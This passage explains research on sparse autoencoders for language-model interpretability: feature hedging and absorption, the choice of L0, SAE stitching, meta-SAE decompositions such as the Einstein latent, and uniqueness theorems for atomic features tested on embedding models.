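Their simplest experiment used data with two perpendicular features and an SAE with only one latent. When the features were independent, the latent learned the more common one correctly, and the decoder offset captured the average amount of the other. The researchers then made the second feature a child of the first, present in a fifth of the inputs that contained the parent and in no others. The latent's direction now included about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent.

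A simple calculation without the offsets gives nearly the same proportion. If the latent points exactly along the parent's direction, the squared error is 0 when the parent occurs alone and 1 when the child occurs with it, for an average of 0.20. Adding 0.24 of the child's direction raises the error to 0.05 when the parent occurs alone but lowers it to 0.55 when both occur, which reduces the average to 0.15. No other mixture does better, so a single latent that represents only the parent isn't the best solution even without a sparsity penalty.

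A sparsity penalty doesn't prevent the mixing in this case, because the child occurs only with the parent, so including it never makes the latent active on additional inputs. When the second feature could also occur alone but was more likely alongside the first, only a strong L1 penalty prevented the mixing. When the second feature was less likely alongside the first, the latent included a negative amount of it, and no penalty removed this. In the last two cases, an SAE with two latents learned both features correctly.

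A hedged latent therefore contains its main feature, plus a little of each feature that tends to occur with it and minus a little of each feature that tends not to. In absorption, the extra part of a child latent's direction is always present when the latent is active, but in hedging it is a compromise that is right on some inputs and wrong on others. Hedging also changes the encoder and decoder in about the same way, so tying their weights doesn't prevent it.

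Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents, and trained it on another 250 million. They also continued training a copy without the new latents. If an old latent had partly represented a feature that now has its own latent, its decoder direction should move away from the new latent's direction. The hedging degree is how much the old directions changed, on average, within the space spanned by the new ones, minus the amount expected for 64 random directions.

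Among SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, those with 4,096 latents or fewer had a much higher hedging degree than wider ones. The hedging degree fell as width increased but was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested. In one case, a single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents responded to style sheets in web pages. Among the existing latents, the one that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets.

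The measure may also count some ordinary splitting as hedging. In the base64 calculation, the single latent pointed along b + 0.25l + 0.25d. If a new latent takes over the digits, the old one moves from that average towards the letters, and part of this change lies along the new latent's direction. Whether the old latent was a broad concept or a blend of two narrow ones depends on whether the model uses b as a unit. The dispute about atomic features therefore affects how much of the measured hedging should count as an error.

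Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption, so no width avoids both. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of increasing size to prevent absorption, but the small inner dictionaries have more hedging because they are narrow.

### Too few active latents

An SAE can have a latent for every feature and still mix features together if too few latents are allowed to be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* demonstrates this with five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so that two are active on average. Four of the features were positively correlated with the fifth. A BatchTopK SAE with five latents recovered all five features when its L0, the average number of active latents per input, was 2. When L0 was 1.8, the latents for those four features each included some of the fifth feature but none of the other three.

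The SAE with the lower L0 started at the correct solution, so training must have moved it away. With negative correlations, the four latents included a negative amount of the shared feature. The mixing grew as the correlation became stronger and as L0 fell. With no correlation there was no mixing, even at an L0 of 1.8. This is consistent with the argument that a limit on active latents also combines independent attributes, because that argument requires spare dictionary entries for the combinations, and this SAE had exactly one latent per feature.

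A larger test used 50 randomly correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 5, every latent in the trained SAE mixed features, but its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions and the same L0. The common practice of comparing SAEs by reconstruction error at a fixed L0 would therefore favour the wrong dictionary. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct.

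The proof in *Sparse but Wrong* uses two features and one active latent per input. In its numerical example, the first feature occurs alone on 40% of inputs and both occur together on another 40%, each at strength 1. A latent for the first feature alone leaves an average squared error of 0.4. Adding 0.62 of the second feature's direction per unit of the first reduces the error to 0.15. In the proof, the other latent stays fixed along the second feature. If that latent could also move, it could point along the sum of the two features and bring the error to zero. That solution is full absorption, because the second feature never occurs alone. An L0 that is too low can lead to either hedging or absorption, depending on how the features occur together and which latents are available.

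The starting L0 also affects what an SAE learns. An SAE that began with an L0 of 20 and gradually moved down to the correct value of 11 learned the right features. One that began with an L0 of 2 and moved up to 11 kept many mixed latents, probably because it had settled into a local optimum.

The correct L0 of a language model is unknown, so *Sparse but Wrong* estimates it from how similar the latents' decoder directions are. Latents that contain parts of the same features should have more similar directions, so the average absolute cosine similarity should be lowest near the correct L0. That was true in the toy models. In BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. In a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, small groups of latents also worked best as classifiers at an L0 of about 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below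 100, so the paper claims that most are too sparse.

The average similarity between latent directions is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best one. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, it was almost flat over a wide range of L0 values above 200. High similarity also isn't direct evidence of mixing, because a model's true features might have similar directions, as the base64 latents do. The case for an L0 near 200 therefore depends heavily on the classification results.

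In the spelling experiments of Chanin and colleagues, by contrast, latents for first letters worked best at an L0 between 25 and 100. The tests aren't directly comparable, because the spelling scores came from single latents and the benchmark combined several. A latent that loses precision as L0 rises lowers the score more when it is the only one used. *Sparse but Wrong* also reports signs that, at an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma 2 2B were active too often and others too rarely. The best L0 may therefore differ from latent to latent, as it did between common and rare letters.

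## Decomposing latents with a second autoencoder

If a latent in a wide SAE combines simpler directions, a narrower SAE trained on the same activations may have a separate latent for each of them, because it has fewer latents available for combinations. The wide SAE's decoder directions may also share components, which a second autoencoder could find. Leask and colleagues (ICLR 2025) tried both approaches, mainly on GPT-2 Small. They call the first approach SAE stitching and the second autoencoder a meta-SAE.

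### Stitching two dictionaries together

All SAEs for a given layer reconstruct the same activation vectors, so the contributions of latents from two of them can be added together. Stitching takes some latents from each SAE, sums their contributions, and averages the two offsets, weighting them by the number of latents each SAE supplies. The averaging makes little difference because the offsets of the GPT-2 SAEs had cosine similarities of at least 0.997.

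In the coloured shapes example, suppose a small SAE has separate latents for blue and square, both active at 1 on a blue square, so the reconstruction is exact. Adding a "blue square" latent from a larger SAE represents the same information twice. The reconstruction becomes twice as long as the input, and the squared error rises from 0 to 2. A rise in error therefore suggests that the added latent overlaps with existing ones. Removing the "blue" and "square" latents brings the error back to 0, with one active latent instead of two. But if the input also has a size that the small SAE can't represent, adding a size latent lowers the error, which suggests that the latent adds new information.

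Leask and colleagues applied this to eight SAEs at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with widths that double from 768 to 98,304 latents. They also used two Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. They couldn't try every combination of latents, so they compared decoder directions instead. For each latent in the larger SAE, they found the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and that of any latent in the smaller one. They call the latent "novel" if this similarity is below a threshold and a "reconstruction latent" if it is above.

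They set the similarity threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B after exploratory tests. Latents below these values tended to reduce the error when added to the smaller SAE, and latents above them tended to increase it. The thresholds are rules of thumb, and a latent with a similarity of 0.5 falls below the threshold on GPT-2 but above it on Gemma.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no match among the 768 in the narrowest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the narrower SAE have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent is active, the wider SAE's mean squared error is 0.29 higher than on other inputs, while the narrower SAE's is 0.59 higher. Adding all 657 latents to the narrower SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, roughly half the gap between the two SAEs. The narrower SAE is therefore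 incomplete, but this doesn't show whether the latents in either SAE are atomic.

Reconstruction latents need to be swapped rather than added. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents whose similarity exceeded the threshold, then swapped each connected group as a whole. By adding the novel latents and then swapping these groups, they turned the SAE with 768 latents into the one with 1,536, and they repeated the process up to 12,288. They did the same between the two Gemma SAEs.

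The swaps almost always lowered L0, but their effect on reconstruction error is less clear. According to the main text, the error fell on average, but according to the appendix, swaps generally increased it. Both could be true if a few swaps lowered the error a lot.

### Latents that match several others

Leask and colleagues describe a latent that matches several latents in the smaller SAE as "an interpolation or composition" of them. Which of the two it is depends on how similar those latents are to each other.

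If two perpendicular latents each have a similarity of 0.7 with a third, they account for 98% of its squared length (0.49 + 0.49), so it is almost exactly their sum. If the two have a similarity of 0.6 with each other, they account for only 61%. The third latent could then be closely related to them but still have a large component of its own, just as the base64 latents for letters and digits are related to each other but distinct. At the threshold for Gemma, even two perpendicular matches may account for only 32%. Multiple matches are therefore strong evidence of composition only when the matched latents are dissimilar. The same angles could also arise if the smaller SAE's latents were the composites.

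Other latents barely change with width. One latent in the SAE with 1,536 latents has a similarity of 0.99 with a latent in the SAE with 768, activates strongly on the same inputs and makes similar next words more likely. Peng and colleagues predict that atomic features persist in this way. The histogram of best matches between these two SAEs has a cluster at high similarity and a long tail of latents without a close match.

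Two SAEs of the same width should match better still if training finds a stable set of latents. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents had a match above 0.7 between GPT-2 SAEs of the same size. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that only 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, even though those SAEs differed only in their random initial weights. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the experiments used different models, layer types and widths. But the lower figure is a reason not to treat the parts of any single latent as a fact about the model, since another training run might not produce that latent.

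### From decoder directions to meta-latents

Stitching needs a second SAE of another width and compares latents mostly one pair at a time, whereas a meta-SAE is used to look for shared parts across a whole dictionary at once. Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced the method in August 2024. A meta-SAE has the same structure as an ordinary SAE, but it is trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of activation vectors.

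The main experiment began with the GPT-2 Small SAE with 49,152 latents. Each latent has a decoder direction with 768 entries, so the training set is a list of 49,152 vectors. The meta-SAE uses the BatchTopK rule and has 2,304 dictionary entries, called meta-latents, of which an average of four are active on each vector. Its reconstruction of the direction d of one latent is

d̂ = a₁m₁ + a₂m₂ + … + c

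where each m is a meta-latent's direction, each a is its activation, and c is an offset. Training adjusts the directions and the encoder to make d̂ as close as possible to d across the whole set. The set is tiny by the standards of SAE training, so the meta-SAE passes over it hundreds or thousands of times. The text on which the original latents are active plays no part in this.

Because its dictionary is small, the meta-SAE has to reuse entries. There are about 21 latents for every meta-latent, and four meta-latents are active on each latent, so a meta-latent contributes to 85 latents on average. A meta-latent that copies a single latent's direction is worthwhile only if that direction is very hard to reconstruct from other meta-latents.

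Researchers interpret a trained meta-latent by looking at the latents on which it is active. If these include latents for Einstein, Newton and mentions of "physics", the meta-latent probably represents science. Many meta-latents have such a clear meaning, but the most frequently active one does not. It is active on 2% of latents, or nearly 1,000, and may represent an average direction for the parts of latents that other meta-latents explain poorly.

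### How much the meta-latents explain

The meta-SAE explains 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions, so its total squared error is 44.53% of the error from replacing every direction with their average. If the decoder directions and meta-latents were all random, the best four of the 2,304 meta-latents would typically capture about 5% of the squared length of a decoder direction with 768 entries. The meta-SAE therefore captures a good deal of structure that many latents share, although nearly half of the variance lies outside it.

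To test whether the decompositions make sense, Leask and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, explain each latent from text that activated it and each meta-latent from what its latents had in common. They then gave the model the explanations of the meta-latents active on one latent and asked it which of five latent explanations was most closely related. On a random sample of 1,000 latents, it chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

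This tests relevance more than composition. The four wrong answers came from random latents, so knowing the general topic would often be enough to pick the right one. If the meta-latents concern sports leagues and Ireland, for example, a latent for rugby is easy to pick out from four unrelated ones. A list of the latent's nearest neighbours might work just as well, even though those neighbours are not parts of the latent. Each meta-latent's explanation is also based on all the latents that use it, including the one to be identified, which could make the task slightly easier.

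A comparison with smaller SAEs gives better evidence that the meta-latents reflect something in the activations. Many meta-latents have no close counterpart (one with a similarity above 0.7) in the SAE with 49,152 latents, but often have one in an SAE with 3,072. This fits the base64 example, in which the wide dictionary has no separate latent for the shared component. The meta-SAE was not trained on activations, yet it learned directions close to those that an SAE of similar size learns from them.

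Bussmann and colleagues then replaced every meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from SAEs with 768 to 6,144 latents. After they further trained just the encoder, the reconstruction was only slightly worse than the original meta-SAE's. Leask and colleagues report the same result and conclude that latents in larger SAEs are composed of latents from smaller ones. At the least, directions from smaller SAEs can rebuild the larger SAE's latents about as well as directions chosen for that purpose.

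Similar directions don't guarantee similar decompositions, however. Bussmann and colleagues connected the 49,152 latents in two networks. The first linked latents that shared a meta-latent, and the second linked latents that were sufficiently similar to the same latent in the SAE with 3,072 latents. They set the similarity threshold so that both networks had the same number of connections, but only 28.92% of the connections were shared. Some of this difference may come from how the connections were defined, because a meta-SAE selects a few directions jointly while cosine similarity scores each direction separately. Bussmann and colleagues think that a sparse regression on the smaller SAE's directions, which would also select them jointly, might give results similar to the meta-SAE's.

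### Einstein in six parts

The best-known decomposition is of latent 11329, which responds to references to Albert Einstein. Bussmann and colleagues list six meta-latents for it. If the six directions were perpendicular to each other and had length one, and the offset were zero, each meta-latent's squared activation would be its share of the latent's squared length.

| Meta-latent | Activation | Share of squared length |
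|---|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 | 9.6% |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 | 9.0% |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 | 6.3% |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 | 4.4% |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 | 4.0% |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 | 3.6% |

Together the six would cover about 37%, and the residual would have a length of 0.79, more than twice the largest activation in the table. The true share could be higher because the directions need not be perpendicular. If every pair had a cosine similarity of 0.1 and the activations gave the best possible fit, the share would be about 55%, so "Einstein equals scientist plus German plus famous person" would still describe only part of the latent.

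Five of the six meta-latents concern what Einstein was or what he is associated with, and the sixth concerns how his name is written. The physics is imprecise. The decomposition includes electricity and energy where one might expect the rarer concepts of relativity or quantum mechanics, because a dictionary of 2,304 entries has to use whatever broad directions it has.

The Einstein latent's nearest neighbours in its own SAE show why cosine similarity alone doesn't find a latent's parts. They include latents for "physics" (0.50), famous scientists and philosophers (0.49), "astronomer" (0.47) and Thomas Edison (0.47), who resembles Einstein but is not a property of him. The six most similar latents in the SAE with 3,072 latents are closer to a list of properties, and include science, prominent figures, Germany and astronomy. But the sixth, with a similarity of 0.29, responds to WikiLeaks, Airbnb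 and other organisations.

Bussmann and colleagues call some of their other examples "slightly cherry-picked". Among these, a latent for rugby has meta-latents for sports activities, sports leagues, words starting with R, and Ireland. A latent for the Android operating system has meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems, and cities in California. One of the latents they chose at random responds to phrases such as "parted ways". Its meta-latents concern ending or stopping, adverbial phrases such as "square off", the words "part" and "piece", crossings and boundaries, and collaborations. Their activations range from 0.18 to 0.35, so by the same calculation they would cover 35% of the latent's squared length. The meta-latent for "part" and "piece" probably reflects the spelling of "parted ways" more than its meaning.

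Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition is lossy. They write that the residual may represent something unique about Einstein, or that it may be decomposable too. A latent that is only a combination, such as "red triangle", leaves no residual once red and triangle are removed. An Einstein latent could instead contain a direction that the model uses only for Einstein, along with directions for science, fame and Germany.

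The second picture is close to feature absorption with several parents. According to Bussmann and colleagues, a mention of Einstein is always a mention of a German, a physicist and a celebrity, so the sparsest solution is for the Einstein latent to include those three directions along with its own. A meta-SAE with too few latents to dedicate one to Einstein would find the parent directions and leave the Einstein-specific direction in the residual. The latent would then be composite, but the model would still have a separate feature for Einstein.

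Bussmann and colleagues draw a related distinction from the philosophy of concepts, citing Laurence and Margolis (1999). On the containment model, a complex concept has other concepts as parts. On the inferential model, a complex concept stands in a special relation to other concepts, usually through a disposition to infer one from another. If SAE latents fit the containment model, some can be more atomic than others. If they fit the inferential model, they are better described as a network of relations, which can be circular, than as a hierarchy, and "German" need not be more basic than "Einstein". Bussmann and colleagues take no position on which model applies, but they note that "Einstein" is arguably a finer-grained concept than "man" and may be the better unit in some contexts.

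### How "talk" divides

Meta-latents can also show what changes when a latent splits. Bussmann and colleagues trained a different meta-SAE on all 195,840 decoder directions from the eight GPT-2 SAEs. In the SAE with 24,576 latents, latent 8326 responds to the word "talk", and only one meta-latent, "talking and speaking", is active on it. They report that latent 8326 splits into seven latents in the SAE with 49,152 latents. They describe six of the seven, and the "talking and speaking" meta-latent is active on all six.

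| Latent in the wider SAE | Other active meta-latents |
|---|---|
| "talk" as a noun | Verbs used as nouns; "conversation", "discussion" or "interview" |
| "talk" as the first word of a sentence | Verbs in the imperative |
| "talk" in the future, as in "let's talk about" | "let's" or "I want to"; regarding a topic |
| "talk" | None |
| "talking" as an adjective, as in "talking point" | Verbs used as adjectives; profane or explicit language |
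| "talking" or "chatting" | "conversation", "discussion" or "interview" |

As in the base64 calculation, the narrower latents contain the shared component plus others specific to their contexts. Most of these additions are easy to understand, though the profane meta-latent has no evident connection with "talking point". Some are grammatical roles that apply to many other verbs. If "verbs used as nouns" and "talking" each recur in other combinations, they are plausibly atomic in both the statistical and the geometric sense.

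However, the design of this meta-SAE favours the result. A broad latent that persists across several SAE widths appears several times in the training data with almost the same direction, so a meta-latent for it reduces the error on every copy. Bussmann and colleagues suspect that this largely explains why the original "talk" latent needs only one meta-latent and the narrower ones need more. The repetition could equally explain why latents in smaller SAEs used fewer meta-latents on average. The example shows that the narrower latents share a component, but it is weak evidence that the broad latent is simpler than they are.

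### Whether ideal latents would also decompose

A commenter on the original post objected more generally that a small meta-SAE that is allowed some error might compress even an ideal set of latents, because ignoring rare properties would add little error. Someone replied that an idealised SAE would have no structure relating its features, so a meta-SAE would have nothing to find, but they were not sure that such an SAE is possible or desirable.

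If the 49,152 directions had no more in common than random vectors do, the meta-SAE could copy 2,304 of them, which would explain 4.7% of the variance, and approximate each of the others with its four best matches, which would add about another 5%. Training could improve on this crude strategy but would hardly reach 55%. Error tolerance alone is therefore not enough to explain the result, and the GPT-2 latents must share a good deal of structure.

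But latents can share structure without being combinations of more basic directions. The base64 latents for letters and digits have similar directions, yet the model may still use each as a single unit. If true features are arranged in this way, a meta-SAE would identify their common directions as parts. The disagreement is about whether atomic features can have related directions. The reply assumes that ideal ones would not, whereas *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes it as unsettled whether such effects reflect a model's own structure or are artefacts of SAEs.

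Another commenter pointed out that a meta-SAE weights concepts differently from an ordinary SAE. An ordinary SAE is trained on activations as often as they occur in text, but a meta-SAE is trained on every decoder direction equally often, so a latent active on one token in a hundred counts no more than one active on one token in a million. Compared with an ordinary SAE of the same size, the meta-SAE should therefore make finer distinctions among rare concepts and coarser ones among common concepts. The commenter suggested sampling each direction in proportion to its latent's average activation over the text.

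The reply called this plausible but described a second effect. A concept that has split into many latents appears many times in the meta-SAE's training data, so a meta-latent for it is useful on many examples. "Talk", for instance, supplies seven training examples, while an unsplit concept supplies one. If common concepts split more, this would partly offset the bias towards rare ones. Nobody in the exchange had measured either effect. The effects matter most for the claim that meta-latents are more basic than latents, because the choice of meta-latents depends on how the original SAE happened to divide its dictionary, as well as on the model.

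Bussmann and colleagues think it plausible that meta-latents are more atomic than the latents they decompose. They don't claim to have found the true atoms of the model's computation, or that repeatedly training meta-SAEs on top of each other would find them. A meta-SAE may itself learn common combinations of the original SAE's combinations. They also say they wouldn't be surprised if meta-latents were about as atomic as the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same width. Meta-latents are closer to perpendicular to each other than the wide SAE's latents are, which could suggest that they are more independent, but the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents are similarly close to perpendicular.

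Nearly all of this evidence concerns atomicity in the geometric sense. Bussmann and colleagues offer only an informal test of the computational sense, in which they use meta-latents to edit facts about cities such as Tokyo and Paris.

### Larger models and null tests

The post's main results come from one SAE at one layer of a small model. The post mentions encouraging early work on Gemma Scope but gives no figures, and the meta-SAE experiments in the later paper still use GPT-2 Small. Leask and colleagues say the weaknesses of their study include testing only two language models and no very large SAEs.

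*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), whose main experiments use Gemma 2 2B, repeats the test on BatchTopK SAEs of five widths. Each meta-SAE had a quarter as many entries as the SAE it decomposed and again used four on average. At the largest width, 36,864 latents, the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance. This matches the GPT-2 figure partly by coincidence, because the task is much easier with a dictionary 25% the size of the original SAE than with one 4.7% of its size. The trend across widths is more informative, with meta-SAEs explaining a larger share of the variance for wider SAEs, as one would expect if wider dictionaries contain more combinations or more families of closely related latents.

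The same experiment included nested Matryoshka SAEs. Meta-SAEs explained only 42% of the variance in the largest one, and the figure stayed roughly constant across widths. The score therefore depends on how the SAE was trained, not only on the geometry of the model's activations. There is no agreed score for atomic features, so 42% could mean that many composites remain or that even atomic features share this much structure.

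Levinson has since used a meta-SAE as part of SAE training on GPT-2 large and Gemma 2 9B. This work tests a remedy more than it replicates the decomposition.

*Exploring decomposability of SAE features* studied Gemma Scope latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, ChatGPT proposed five components and wrote three phrases for each component, and the author measured whether the latent was active on them. About 35% of the latents were active on all of their components. Others were active on only some, such as a latent labelled as Danish history and politics that was active mostly on war and the German occupation. About a third were never active, often because ChatGPT's phrases described a pattern, such as curly braces, without including the characters.

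These percentages don't estimate how many latents are composite. A "red triangle" latent should be inactive on a red circle, because its encoder responds to the two attributes together. A latent that is active on each proposed component separately is more likely to be broad than composite. The experiment also tests how well the descriptions predict a latent's activity, which depends on the encoder, whereas a meta-SAE decomposes the decoder.

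Null tests, which apply a measure where it should find little or nothing, would make the meta-SAE results easier to interpret. Bussmann and colleagues included one, a meta-SAE with random decoder directions. It tests whether learned directions do better than random ones, but not whether the structure they capture comes from latents being composed of more basic directions.

Results for ordinary SAEs suggest that interpretable explanations are a weak test by themselves. *SAEBench* (2025) compared SAEs for a trained language model with SAEs for one with random weights. The SAEs for the trained model scored only slightly higher on automated interpretability, even though the random model had learned nothing about language. The benchmark did not involve meta-latents, but it used the same general kind of evidence as the 73% result, since both tested whether a language model can match explanations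 to latents.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets up a stricter comparison by keeping parts of the SAE random. One version freezes the decoder directions at their random starting values, another lets them move only a limited distance, and a third freezes the encoder. The second version is based on the observation that the SAE's loss levels off early, while the decoder directions are still close to where they began. If the GPT-2 SAE behaved the same way, part of each latent's residual could be left over from the random start. Part of the missing 63% of the Einstein latent would then be noise rather than a unique feature of Einstein or a set of undiscovered parts.

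Training a meta-SAE on several SAEs that differ only in their random initialization could test this. A residual that reappeared in each run's Einstein latent would have to come from the model or the text, whereas one that changed between runs would probably be noise. A second control could use an SAE trained on synthetic data whose atomic features are given similar directions. If a meta-SAE explained about 55% of the variance there too, the GPT-2 figure would no longer count as evidence of composition.

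## The theory that atomic features exist and larger dictionaries find them

An SAE can be full of composite latents even if the model it describes has atomic features, and Peng and colleagues argue that this is usually the case. They say that SAEs that are too small or too sparse blend the atomic features, while larger ones with suitable sparsity separate them. They start from the linear representation hypothesis, prove that it implies a unique set of atomic features under certain conditions, and test the consequences on two large embedding models.

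### The postulate

The theory makes one assumption about the model:

f(x) = Az(x)

x is a text, and f(x) is the vector of d numbers that the model computes for it. The matrix A has M columns, each a direction of length one, and z(x) lists the strength of each of the M features in the text. Strengths are never negative, and at most K are above zero for any one text. M can be much larger than d, while K is smaller than d. A and z together form the atomic dictionary. The equation is exact, so it would not hold for a model that also stored some information in another form.

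The directions must also satisfy the lower restricted isometry property, which means that any weighted sum of at most 2K directions, with positive or negative weights, must be at least a fixed fraction γ as long as the vector of weights. This prevents small groups of directions from canceling out, even approximately.

This condition ensures that the vector determines the features. If two different lists of K strengths produced the same vector, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2K directions equal to zero, which the condition forbids. Random directions satisfy the condition with high probability if d is large enough compared with log M. But the condition excludes some dictionaries that an SAE could learn. For example, "blue", "square" and "blue square" can't all be entries when K is 2 or more, because the first two add up to a multiple of the third.

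### Why the dictionary is unique

Peng and colleagues consider rival dictionaries that reproduce the same vectors exactly and also satisfy the condition on cancellation. They call a rival efficient if, compared with the atomic dictionary, it has (1) the same number of entries and the same maximum number active, (2) a lower maximum, or (3) fewer entries and a maximum below 2K. Their first theorem states that every efficient dictionary is the atomic dictionary with its entries in a different order. Reordering doesn't change the number of entries, so a rival with fewer entries must use at least 2K of them on some text.

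The theorem requires every possible set of K atoms to occur together in some texts. Across those texts, the atoms' strengths must vary enough that no finite number of lower-dimensional slices contains all the combinations of strengths.

The proof is easiest to follow with K = 2. Each pair of atoms then spans a plane, and richness means that the activations on that plane don't all lie on a finite number of lines. If the rival dictionary also uses at most two directions at a time, each of its finitely many pairs covers either the whole plane or at most one line in it. Finitely many lines can't cover all the activations, so one of the rival's pairs must span the same plane. The plane of atoms 1 and 2 meets the plane of atoms 1 and 3 only in the line through atom 1, so the rival's two matching pairs must share a direction on that line. Since strengths can't be negative, that direction is atom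 1 rather than its opposite.

For rivals with fewer than M entries, the proof links each atom to the rival directions needed to rebuild it. If the rival always uses fewer than 2K directions at once, a counting argument shows that each atom can be matched with a different linked direction. The rival then has at least M entries, which contradicts the assumption.

If the atoms point in random directions, a smaller dictionary needs far more active entries. A dictionary with M′ entries must sometimes use at least 1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M of them. In 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary 10% smaller than the atomic one would need at least 309 active entries on some text. The bound is this high because it assumes exact reconstruction, which no trained SAE achieves.

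Peng and colleagues point out that the first theorem doesn't prove that atomic features exist. Its conclusion is so strong that one could even take it as a reason to doubt the postulate.

### Why coloured shapes escape the theorem

The coloured shapes have six attributes, with two active on each object, so M = 6 and K = 2. A dictionary with one latent for each of the nine colour-shape pairs differs from the dictionary of six attributes, yet it reproduces every object exactly with a single active latent. It satisfies the condition on cancellation for k = 1, because the cosine similarity between any two of its directions is at most 0.5. It also counts as efficient, because it needs at most one active latent per object instead of two.

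This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the coloured shapes aren't rich. One reason is that every attribute has strength 1, so all blue squares share one activation vector instead of spreading over a plane. If the strengths varied continuously, nine fixed directions used one at a time couldn't reproduce every object.

The second reason, which is harder to remove, is that some attributes never occur together. Nothing is both red and green, or both a circle and a square, so only the nine colour-shape pairs occur out of the 15 pairs of attributes. Richness requires all 15, so the theorem can't rule out combined latents for this kind of data. Real text also has many mutually exclusive properties. For example, a word has only one first letter, and a city is usually in only one country.

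### What a small dictionary recovers

The first theorem also assumes exact reconstruction, and an SAE usually has fewer latents than there are atoms. The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, applies to dictionaries with m latents, at most K of them active at a time. If such a dictionary's average squared error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, it must contain close matches for the atoms that are common enough.

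The theorem guarantees recovery of every atom whose prevalence, the share of texts in which it occurs, is at least C × T(m), where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. The tail mass, T(m), is the sum of the prevalences of all atoms except the m most common. It equals the average number of active atoms per text that a dictionary of those m atoms would miss. An atom is recovered if some latent points in nearly the same direction and is active on nearly the same texts.

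The guarantee covers few atoms. Suppose prevalence falls with the square of an atom's rank, so that the tenth atom is a hundredth as common as the first. The tail mass beyond atom m is then roughly proportional to 1/m. Even if C were 1, an SAE with 65,536 latents would be guaranteed to recover only the 256 most common atoms. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak, but their simulated SAEs recover a much larger share.

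The proof starts from the dictionary of the m most common atoms, whose average squared error is at most K × T(m). The learned dictionary's error can't be much higher, so it must accurately reconstruct most combinations containing any atom that is common compared with the tail mass. The hard step is to show that a single group of K latents spans each such combination, since many groups could in principle each cover a small part of it. The condition on cancellation rules this out by forcing activations that are close together to have similar strengths, so a strongly active latent stays active nearby. Intersecting the groups then isolates individual atoms, as in the first proof.

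This theorem requires that whenever one atom is present, any given other atom is absent with at least some fixed probability. The strengths must also vary continuously over their whole range. Some combinations of atoms may never occur. Coloured shapes with varying strengths meet these requirements, because blue occurs without square two-thirds of the time and never occurs with red. An SAE with six latents and k = 2 should therefore learn the separate attributes if it gets close enough to the lowest loss.

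This result is compatible with the earlier argument that spare latents often go to combinations, because the theorem relies on assumptions that restrict combinations. It sets the number of active latents to the true K, which removes most of the incentive to combine under TopK. It also considers only dictionaries that satisfy the condition on cancellation. With K = 2, the nine pair latents fail this condition because red circle minus red square plus green square minus green circle equals zero. Ordinary SAE training does not impose the condition, so a trained SAE may learn combinations that the theorem excludes.

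### Parents and children

The recovery principle doesn't cover hierarchies, because a child feature such as "labrador" never occurs without its parent "dog". A third theorem deals with families of one parent and two children, in which exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. An SAE needs three latents for each family, so the tail mass now covers the families beyond the first m/3. For every family that is common enough, the SAE has one latent that is active on nearly the same texts as the parent and one for each child.

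The theorem guarantees when these latents are active, but not their directions. Suppose a parent with direction p has strength 0.4 and its child with direction c has strength 0.6. The vector 0.4p + 0.6c also equals 0.7p + 0.6(c − 0.5p). A dictionary with the directions p and c − 0.5p would reconstruct the vector just as well, with both latents active on the same texts as before. The child's latent could include a negative multiple of its parent's direction, in which case it wouldn't be atomic in the geometric sense.

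Feature absorption uses the same identity in reverse, adding the parent's direction to the child's latent and subtracting from the parent latent's activation. In this example, adding one full unit of the parent's direction would leave the parent latent with an activation of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which an SAE can't produce. Peng and colleagues assume that a child can be much stronger than its parent, in which case even a small amount of absorption causes errors on some texts. Chanin and colleagues' derivation assumes that the parent and child both always have strength 1. Whether absorption should disappear from a good enough SAE therefore depends on how parent and child strengths are related in real models.

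### Tests on two embedding models

An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, mainly so that search systems can compare texts. Peng and colleagues used two such models, Google's gemini-embedding-2, with 3,072 dimensions, and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, with 4,096. They computed vectors for about 90 million questions, answers and passages, then trained TopK SAEs with widths doubling from 512 to 131,072. The number of active latents rose with width, from 32 to 64 to 128.

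The first prediction is that many latents in a small SAE reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, requiring the decoder directions in each pair to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They called a latent persistent if it had a partner in each larger SAE. The last column of the table shows how many Gemini latents had a partner in an SAE of the same width with a different random seed.

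| Width | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched across seeds, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 303 (59.2%) | 259 (50.6%) | 470 (91.8%) |
| 4,096 | 2,974 (72.6%) | 2,841 (69.4%) | 3,564 (87.0%) |
| 32,768 | 15,881 (48.5%) | 12,750 (38.9%) | 17,856 (54.5%) |

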